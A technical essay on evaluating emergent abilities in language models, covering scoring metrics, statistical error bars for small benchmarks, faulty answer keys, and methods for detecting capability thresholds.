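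On four-option questions whose correct letters are evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both ignore the question, so a model can halve its Brier score just by learning to spread its probability evenly. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model knows something about the questions, and the tested models went below 0.75 only after their loss had passed the tipping point.

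Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then be consistent with a jump from guessing to better-than-chance performance. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, draws the lesson that whether a metric is continuous matters less than how it compares with the level that shows mastery of the task.

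The probability of the right answer alone has a similar weakness. An earlier study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found that this probability rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. But the probability of the wrong options rose too, and the two diverged only late in training. Until then, the models were learning the general form of an answer but could not yet distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

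Edit distance can mislead too. A model that adds stray tokens to its answers can reduce its edit distance by learning when to stop, without getting better at arithmetic. Wu and Lo (2024) tested models on unscrambling words in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They found that edit distance improved among the smaller models and then levelled off, while exact match showed the usual flat stretch followed by a jump. The two scores were only weakly related, so a forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other.

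### Which metric is the right one

Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, defends exact match in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. Edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally good answers because each has one wrong digit.

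*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this effect to hurdling. An athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar because they have a chain of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. With 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of its attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. The rise is more gradual if a model can notice and repair its mistakes, but completed attempts are still the relevant measure for someone worried about a dangerous task.

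Both sides can be right, because they defend different claims. If models suddenly start to complete a task, the jump in usefulness is real, whatever happens to the probability of each token. But it isn't evidence that the models learned anything suddenly, and it may have been predictable from a smoother score. Wei agrees that finding such a score would be very significant, but he had seen no good evidence that one could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. He also points to tasks where smoother scores jump. On a task that asks for words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and some BIG-bench tasks jump at the same model size even under metrics that give partial credit.

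Forecasting has improved since then, though mostly for abilities that have already appeared. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including exact-match ones. They fitted the accuracy *Q* to training compute *C* with

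$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

after rescaling the multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. This has the same form as the exact-match formula, with compute in place of size. Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on the word problems of GSM8K. Predicting accuracy directly also worked better than predicting a smoother score first and then converting it.

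However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method describes how an ability grows once it is visible, but a developer whose models all still score at chance could not use it.

Many tasks are also less regular than these twelve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and reports that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also attributes some reported jumps, but not all, to metrics. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during a single training run. Even under a continuous score, training runs of the same model can split into failed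 and successful clusters.

### What an average hides

The *p<sup>L</sup>* argument assumes that because the average loss falls smoothly, the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that individual tokens usually behave differently. In more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed validation texts. It typically stayed high, dropped over a short interval, and then levelled off. They describe the loss on token *i* with an S-shaped curve:

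$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)\big)\right]$$

Here *a* is the position on the scale axis (training steps, amount of data or model size) and *σ* is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The drop is centred on *τ<sub>i</sub>*, its size is Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, and *λ<sub>i</sub>* sets how abrupt it is. The loss then settles at ℓ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>post</sup>. The loss drops early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, so the average loss over all tokens is a smooth curve.

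A smooth average loss can therefore hide abrupt learning of particular things. If all the tokens of an answer depend on one piece of knowledge, they may become predictable at about the same point, and exact match will then jump because the model has learned something. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) clustered examples whose loss changed together during training. In both arithmetic and English text, they found sudden improvements within clusters that the overall loss curve had hidden.

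Averaging over a benchmark can also create an apparent threshold if progress on some questions cancels decline on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists mixing easy and hard questions as a source of false jumps, alongside all-or-nothing scoring. Wu and Lo, who offer the most detailed evidence, ran 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks known for jumps, including MMLU (14,042 questions). They scored each answer by −(*q* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *q* is the right option's share of the probability given to the options. This score is continuous and ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options. It still rose sharply on MMLU and on BIG-bench arithmetic, though not on a set of questions in Persian.

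Next they sorted the questions by difficulty, using the average score of the models below the jump, and plotted each level separately. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, in a U shape. On the easiest questions, it improved, declined, and then improved again. Below the jump the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until about the point where performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

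Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task that misleads them on the hard questions. For example, one question asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow. On average, small models gave a probability of only 18% to the correct answer and 29% to the answer that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that guessed at random would do better than one that overlooked the negation.

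The sorting alone may produce part of this pattern. When small models are guessing, a question counts as easy if they happened to favour the right option, and models with different biases will tend to do worse on it. The easiest MMLU group includes a question about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, while the hardest includes one about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. Three benchmarks without jumps did not show the pattern, which counts against this explanation. But models improved steadily on those benchmarks, so guessing probably mattered less. The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used the right option's raw probability instead of its share of the total across the options, performance no longer declined with scale at any difficulty on two of the three datasets they checked.

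### Forecasting a jump from easy and hard questions

If the flat average conceals two moving trends, extending each of them might predict the jump. Wu and Lo's method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only the models below the threshold:

1. Divide the questions into three levels of difficulty.
2. Fit one curve to the scores on the easy questions (a polynomial of degree 5) and another to the scores on the hard ones (degree 2).
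3. Extend both curves to larger amounts of compute and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two scores among the small models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration. On an analogy task where accuracy was falling slightly before the jump, the S-shaped curve predicted no change, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted too large a rise.

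This is better evidence of a warning signal than anything available when Wei wrote, but the forecasts relied on thresholds chosen with the larger models' results in view. Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on the full curve, at about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for MMLU and at 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the Persian questions. The method then used every model up to that point, so it only had to predict a rise that was about to begin. Forecasts from somewhat earlier cutoffs mostly kept the right shape, although one for MMLU failed.

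They also chose the polynomials after seeing the shapes they wanted to fit. Polynomials of degree 7 for the easy questions, or degree 4 or 6 for the hard ones, gave poor forecasts. A developer without results from larger models would not know which degree to use, or whether the rise was one or ten doublings of compute away.

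## How small and faulty benchmarks produce false gaps

Even with a well-chosen scoring rule, a score is only an estimate of what a model can do. A different set of similar items would give a somewhat different score, and on a short benchmark that difference can look like a gap between model tiers. The answer key may also be wrong for some items, so a model loses credit for correct answers.

### How far a score can be from the true accuracy

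Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy *p* on the whole pool, and the score on *n* items is an estimate of it. The typical distance between the two is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 items, 5 for 100 and 2.2 for 500. Halving it takes four times as many items. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so a model that scores 50% on 50 items could have a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 64%.

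Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of exactly 50%, and each takes a 50-item test. If their errors are independent, the expected distance between the highest and lowest scores is 3.08 standard errors, or about 22 points. The scores would typically range from roughly 39% to 61%, with gaps that someone could mistake for a threshold. The top score would overstate that model's true accuracy by about 11 points. Noise also inflates leading scores on public leaderboards, though by less. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that it adds more than a point to the leading score on 7 of 14 benchmarks.

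In practice the errors are not independent, because the models usually answer the same items, and an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. Part of the sampling error therefore moves all ten scores up or down together and creates no gaps. If *ρ* is the correlation between two models' results across items, the expected range of the ten scores is

$$\text{range} \approx 3.08 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

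*ρ* is typically about 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for models of similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.41 times as large. At *ρ* = 0.5, the ten equal models would spread over about 15 points instead of 22.

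The shared part of the error still matters when a study compares scores with a fixed pass mark. An unusually hard sample of items can put a whole group of models below the mark without changing the gaps between them.

### Intervals for few items and extreme scores

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the normal approximation, which works well for thousands of items and mid-range scores but badly for scores close to zero. Claims about thresholds often depend on small models with such scores. If a model gets all 50 items wrong, its estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is exactly zero.

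The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within *z* = 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy and not from the score. For an observed score *p̂*, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same result. It starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* correct answers out of *n*, the distribution over accuracy is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

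| Correct answers out of 50 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.0% |
| 2 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 1.2% to 13.5% |
| 25 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 36.6% to 63.4% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items many times, also missed the true value too often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were reliable at every size and take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a short benchmark.

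### How many items it takes to detect a gap

Suppose a small model has a true accuracy of 45% and a larger one 55%. A study wants an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. The number of items it needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the gap and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single item. If the results are independent, *V* = 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, and the study needs about 390 items. If both models answer the same items and their results correlate at 0.5, *V* is half as large and about 195 items are enough.

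A study with 50 items would detect this 10-point gap only about 17% of the time if it compared the models' total scores, and 30% of the time if it compared their answers item by item. When it did detect the gap, it would exaggerate it. Even in the item-by-item comparison, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so the published results would show the real 10-point gap only as one of about 14 points or more.

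Detecting a small gap takes a much larger benchmark. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, in an example where each model's score on a question is its probability of answering correctly. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third between the models. But Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5, which would give a variance of 1/12 and require only about 730 questions.

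### Why comparing item by item is sharper

The item-by-item method is called a paired comparison. Its standard error is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

so the more the models agree about which items are hard, the smaller the error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the evidence comes entirely from the items on which the two models differ. Suppose model A gets 20 of 50 items right and model B gets 30. If B alone solves 11 items and A alone solves one, McNemar's test, which asks how often a fair coin would split 12 items so unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.006. If B alone solves 18 and A alone solves 8, about what independent errors would produce, the p-value is 0.076. The two totals are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

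Pairing helps mainly when the models have similar accuracy, for example when a study needs to show that two models near a cut point differ. It helps less when their accuracies are far apart, because their scores can't be strongly correlated. If one model has 5% accuracy and the other 60%, the correlation is at most 0.19, even if the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. A gap that wide is easy to detect without pairing.

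*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does these calculations. It takes per-item results and returns Wilson intervals, paired tests and the number of items a comparison needs. Chandrahas also applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which might have shown some of these gaps to be real.

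### Repeated answers

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same item correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The variance of a score therefore has two parts, one from the choice of items and one from the randomness of the answers. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's chance of success on item *i*, and it answers every item *K* times, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

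In an example from Miller, a model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same item is 1/6. On 50 items, the standard error falls from 7.1 points with one answer per item to 5 points with four, but more answers cannot bring it below 4.1. A study that treated four answers to each of 50 items as 200 separate items would report a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.

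Repetition and pairing work well together, because pairing removes much of the error from the choice of items and repetition removes the rest. For a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that the difference from another model must reach about 11 points to be significant without either method, 8 points with one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Some studies avoid random answers by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, to zero. Miller advises against this. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so on a true-or-false item, a small improvement from a 45% to a 55% chance of being correct appears as a jump from 0 to 1. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, the variance between items also triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the benefit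 of removing the randomness.

### Items that are not independent

Benchmark items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or many variants of one arithmetic problem. A model that misunderstands the passage may miss all the questions about it. The formula for sibling models applies here too. With *m* items in each group and a correlation *ρ* within groups, *n* items give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

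Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer the variants repeatedly, then drew thousands of 100-problem tests from the results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test had ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems in a ten-template test gave only as much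 information as about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals for these tests contained the model's score on the full pool of problems in only 51% of the draws.

Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Results on tasks from the same repository have a correlation of only about 0.03, so 40 tasks from two repositories give about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

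Many tests of a single skill, such as adding numbers or counting items, use one template. A small model that misreads the template may fail every variant, and adding more variants of the same template will not show whether the model lacks the skill or only misread the format.

Correcting for groups after the fact works only when there are enough groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction still gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. In Qiu's ten-template tests, resampling whole templates raised interval coverage to 85%. Widening the ordinary interval by a factor estimated from other templates raised coverage to at least 93%. When a benchmark is small, researchers can therefore estimate this factor from earlier results on similar items.

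### A score of zero may be missing data

Under exact match, a model that gets each token right 60% of the time completes only about 0.6% of ten-token answers. On a benchmark of 100 items, its chance of scoring zero is

$$(1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 0.55$$

So more than half the time, the study would record that the model cannot do the task at all. The test would need about 500 items to have a 95% chance of showing at least one success. A test's resolution is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero.

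A benchmark with too few items to distinguish low success rates can make steady growth look like a threshold. Suppose four models have true success rates of 0.06%, 0.6%, 6% and 60%, each ten times the one before. On 100 items, the first would probably score 0, the second 0 or 1, the third about 6 and the fourth about 60. A chart of these scores would look flat and then rise suddenly, even though the growth rate never changed.

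Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem when scores are close to chance. A score of 25% on 100 four-option questions is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 34%. Showing that a model with a true accuracy of 27% does better than guessing takes about 3,700 questions, so a score "at chance" on a short test often means only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference from guessing.

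One way to improve resolution is to let the model try each item many more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, did this with a method called PassUntil. The model answers the same item again and again until it has succeeded *r* times. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is

$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, which let them measure success rates near 0.00001.

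They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and one on a mixture of code and other text. On three tasks, success rates rose steadily with model size, starting far below what an ordinary test could detect. One of these tasks, guessing a film from a string of emoji, was a standard example of an emergent ability. log(−log *PU*) fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, as the exact-match formula predicts.

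Hu and colleagues then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest model's success rates. They fitted a separate curve to each item. For the hardest items, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Task | Training text | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | Mixed | 0.352% | 0.346% |
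| Films from emoji | Mixed | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction was off by only 0.05% of the measured value, but the last was 19% too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the prediction. Still, PassUntil revealed a trend across the series that a conventional 100-item test could not have shown. On such a test, a model that succeeds 0.26% of the time would usually score zero, and so would every smaller model.

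Better resolution did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, performance rose smoothly but curved upward from the straight line, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit on attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a sequence of reasoning steps that each follow the straight-line pattern would slow growth, so it could not explain the acceleration. They propose that the network contains competing mechanisms for the task and that a faster-growing one takes over at larger sizes. This fits the curves, but they did not look for such mechanisms inside the models.

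PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple choice, because a model that guesses will soon succeed on any item. Its estimates are too high on average when *r* is small. If the true success rate is 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7% with *r* = 1 and 1.9% with *r* = 2. With *r* = 1, the method overestimates lower rates by a larger factor, so it understates how fast models improve when their success rates are near zero.

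Whether a tiny success rate matters depends on the use. A chatbot that answers correctly 0.6% of the time is useless to someone who asks once, but someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running generated code, has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 500 attempts. If answers to a dangerous task can be checked this way, a score of zero on 100 items is poor evidence of safety.

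### Wrong answer keys

More items and more attempts reduce random error, but they do not help if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the items have wrong keys, the model's accuracy is *p*, and *w* is the rate at which it happens to give the wrong answer that the key demands. Its observed accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,p + e\,w$$

On a four-option test, a model that spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options has *w* = (1 − *p*)/3. With 10% of the keys wrong, the effect is:

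| True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 25% |
| 50% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 81.3% |
| 98% | 88.3% |
| 100% | 90% |

Guessing still scores the same, but a perfect model scores only 90%. Every gap is multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, or about 0.87 here, so detecting a given true gap takes a third more items. The false ceiling also makes strong models look as if they had stopped improving. A curve that rises from the guessing level and then flattens resembles a step between two tiers, even if errors in the answer key cause the flattening.

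Real benchmarks have had faults on this scale. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, which would limit a model that merely solved the tasks correctly to about 84%. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, a May 2026 review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all four difficulty tiers. The answers are nearly impossible to guess, so a perfect model would score about 67% if a third of the answer keys were wrong.

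Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, measured how much a better key changes the gaps between models. In their benchmark, a model reads a sentence and chooses which dictionary sense a marked word has. An earlier team had already corrected the original key in 2022. Philippov and colleagues asked three lexicographers to review 363 of its 4,917 items, all of them items on which language models disputed the key. A label changed only if at least two of the three agreed on another sense. This changed 211 labels, and the team removed 56 items on which the reviewers could not settle on an answer. They then scored the same predictions, on the same 4,861 remaining items, with all three keys:

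| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| SANDWiCH (a specialised system) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

As the answer key changed, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o-mini grew from 9.2 points to 10.8 and then to 12.9, even though both models' answers stayed the same. SANDWiCH was ahead of both leading language models under the original key but about 10 points behind them under the latest one.

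The simple formula underestimates this effect because it assumes that faults fall on items at random. The latest correction changed 4.3% of the labels in use and widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o-mini from 10.8 to 12.9 points. If both models had the same chance of matching a wrong key, the gap under the old key would have been about 12.3 points. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 of the possible 4.3 points from the correction and GPT-4o-mini only 1.7, so the faults were concentrated on items where the stronger model had a large advantage.

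The selection of items could have favoured GPT-5.5, since the lexicographers saw an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed its label. But Claude-Fable-5 came out after the selection and still gained 3.3 points, so most of the widening does not depend on how the items were selected. Philippov and colleagues warn against reading the 211 corrections as an error rate for the whole benchmark, because nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items.

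Wrong answer keys can also create a gap between equally able models if one of them matches the wrong keys unusually often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports such a case among reward models, which rate the answers of other models during training. One model agreed with 78% of the labels that the researchers identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. If 10% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, the model would gain 4 points over similar models from those labels. The model may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

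Land and Bikel found the suspect labels by looking for items on which stronger models do worse. They collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and described each item with a standard curve from educational testing:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here *θ* is a model's overall ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and *σ* again rises from 0 to 1. The chance of matching the key starts at *c* for weak models and approaches *d* for strong ones. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often, and the key is probably wrong. A panel of AI judges agreed in 95% of the 200 most suspicious cases.

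Many of the faults were copied from older benchmarks or came from automatic rules that marked an answer correct because of its format. Other items had no single right answer, such as one that asked for an angle in a triangle and offered two responses that both gave 37°.

The method could also flag a question that is correct but misleading. On the hardest questions in Wu and Lo's study, performance fell with model size before it recovered. If performance is still falling at the largest model tested, the question looks like one with a wrong answer key. Deleting it automatically would remove evidence about how the ability develops, so someone who knows the subject needs to check flagged questions first.

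## Finding the cut point and testing for a step

Even with reliable scores and a sensible scale axis, researchers have to decide where the cut point lies and whether performance jumps there or just rises past a level that matters. Different methods place the cut point differently, and nearly all of them return one even when the scores contain no step.

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (August 2026) gives enough detail to try several methods on the same scores. It studies load balancers, which are programs that spread web requests over a group of servers. Aman Chauhan and Vishnu Pendyala made about a third of the servers return errors on 5% of requests. Each language model then had ten minutes to find the faulty servers and cut them off from traffic, making a decision every ten seconds. The researchers tested 15 models in 8 to 24 runs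 each, on groups of three to nine servers.

They compared the servers that a model cut off with the servers that were faulty. Precision, *P*, is the share of cut-off servers that were faulty, and recall, *R*, is the share of faulty servers that the model cut off. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The exact-match rate here is the share of runs in which the two sets of servers were identical.

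| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | F1 | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 350M | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.656 | 0.250 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 1 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.375 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
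| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 4 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 | 2 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.9 | 3.6 | 0.921 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 | 4 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 0.877 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 0.968 | 0.938 |

Chauhan and Pendyala place the cut point between Granite 4.0 Micro and Qwen3 4B. They describe it as a capability threshold near 3 billion active parameters.

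### Ways of locating a cut

The simplest method is inspection, which is apparently how Chauhan and Pendyala found their line. People notice gaps easily, but which gaps they notice depends on the chart. A logarithmic axis, for example, spreads the small models apart. It is also hard to measure how often a person would see a threshold in scores that have none. With a formula, by contrast, a computer can count the false alarms across thousands of simulated datasets.

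Srivastava and colleagues, who created BIG-bench, introduced a formula called breakthroughness for this purpose in 2022. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give it in this form, for scores *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on in order of model size:

$$B = \pm\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst. A related measure, linearity, uses the mean instead of the median. A single large jump among small changes barely affects the median but greatly increases the mean, so it produces high breakthroughness and low linearity.

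A perfectly steady rise through *n* models has a breakthroughness of *n* − 1, which is 14 for the 15 load-balancer models. When these models are ordered by total parameters, their F1 scores have a breakthroughness of 14 and their exact-match rates have a breakthroughness of 8, so neither score shows a breakthrough by this measure.

Breakthroughness ignores how far apart the models are in size, and it depends heavily on which models the study includes. If models are again scored by exact match on ten-token answers, and the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size, six models with losses from 1.6 down to 0.05 would score 0%, 0.03%, 1.8%, 13.5%, 36.8% and 60.7%, for a breakthroughness of 5.2. Adding three smaller models that all score about zero raises it to 48, although the underlying curve is the same and smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues call the formula an emergence score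 but accept that it only suggests emergence. Zhao and colleagues also found that chance in training can decide the result. When they trained small networks to count, some random seeds gave a curve with very high breakthroughness and others gave a nearly straight line.

Another approach looks for the point where the curve turns upward most sharply. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a score *f* as

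$$\operatorname{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\Big(\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]\Big)$$

which is the position *t* where the gain over the next stretch of length Δ most exceeds the gain over the previous one. They used it on training steps, to date two events in the training of BERT, an early language model. First, some of its attention heads began to follow the grammatical links between words, and soon afterwards its accuracy on a grammar test rose. Training steps suit the method because one training run supplies as many measurements as the researchers care to save. On an axis of model size, every point costs another training run, and the researcher has to guess the values in between.

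The choice of Δ matters too, since a short distance picks up noise and a long one merges separate changes. The formula can also find a break where there is no jump. On the smooth ten-token curve, with Δ set to a tenfold increase in size, it finds a break at the model that scores 13.5%.

To look for a step directly, one can fit two flat lines, one on each side of a cut *c*, and choose the cut that leaves the smallest squared error:

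$$S(c) = \sum_{x_i < c}(y_i - \bar y_{\text{below}})^2 + \sum_{x_i \ge c}(y_i - \bar y_{\text{above}})^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the size of model *i*, and the bars mark the average score on each side of the cut. *S*(*c*) changes only when the cut passes a tested size, so there are few cuts to try. Economists call this method threshold regression. *Threshold Regression with Nonparametric Sample Splitting* (Lee and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a tipping point in housing, where the white population of a neighbourhood falls substantially once the minority share passes some level. *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (Chen and Stengos, 2026) requires a minimum number of cases on each side, so that one odd case can't form a group of its own.

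When each side must have at least three models, the best-fitting cut point for the exact-match rates is between 3 and 4 billion total parameters, where Chauhan and Pendyala placed theirs. For F1, it is between 1.7 and 2 billion, where the squared error is 0.37, compared with 0.47 at the published cut point.

A hinge, also called segmented regression, lets the slope change at the cut without a jump:

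$$y = a + bx + d\,\max(0,\ x - c)$$

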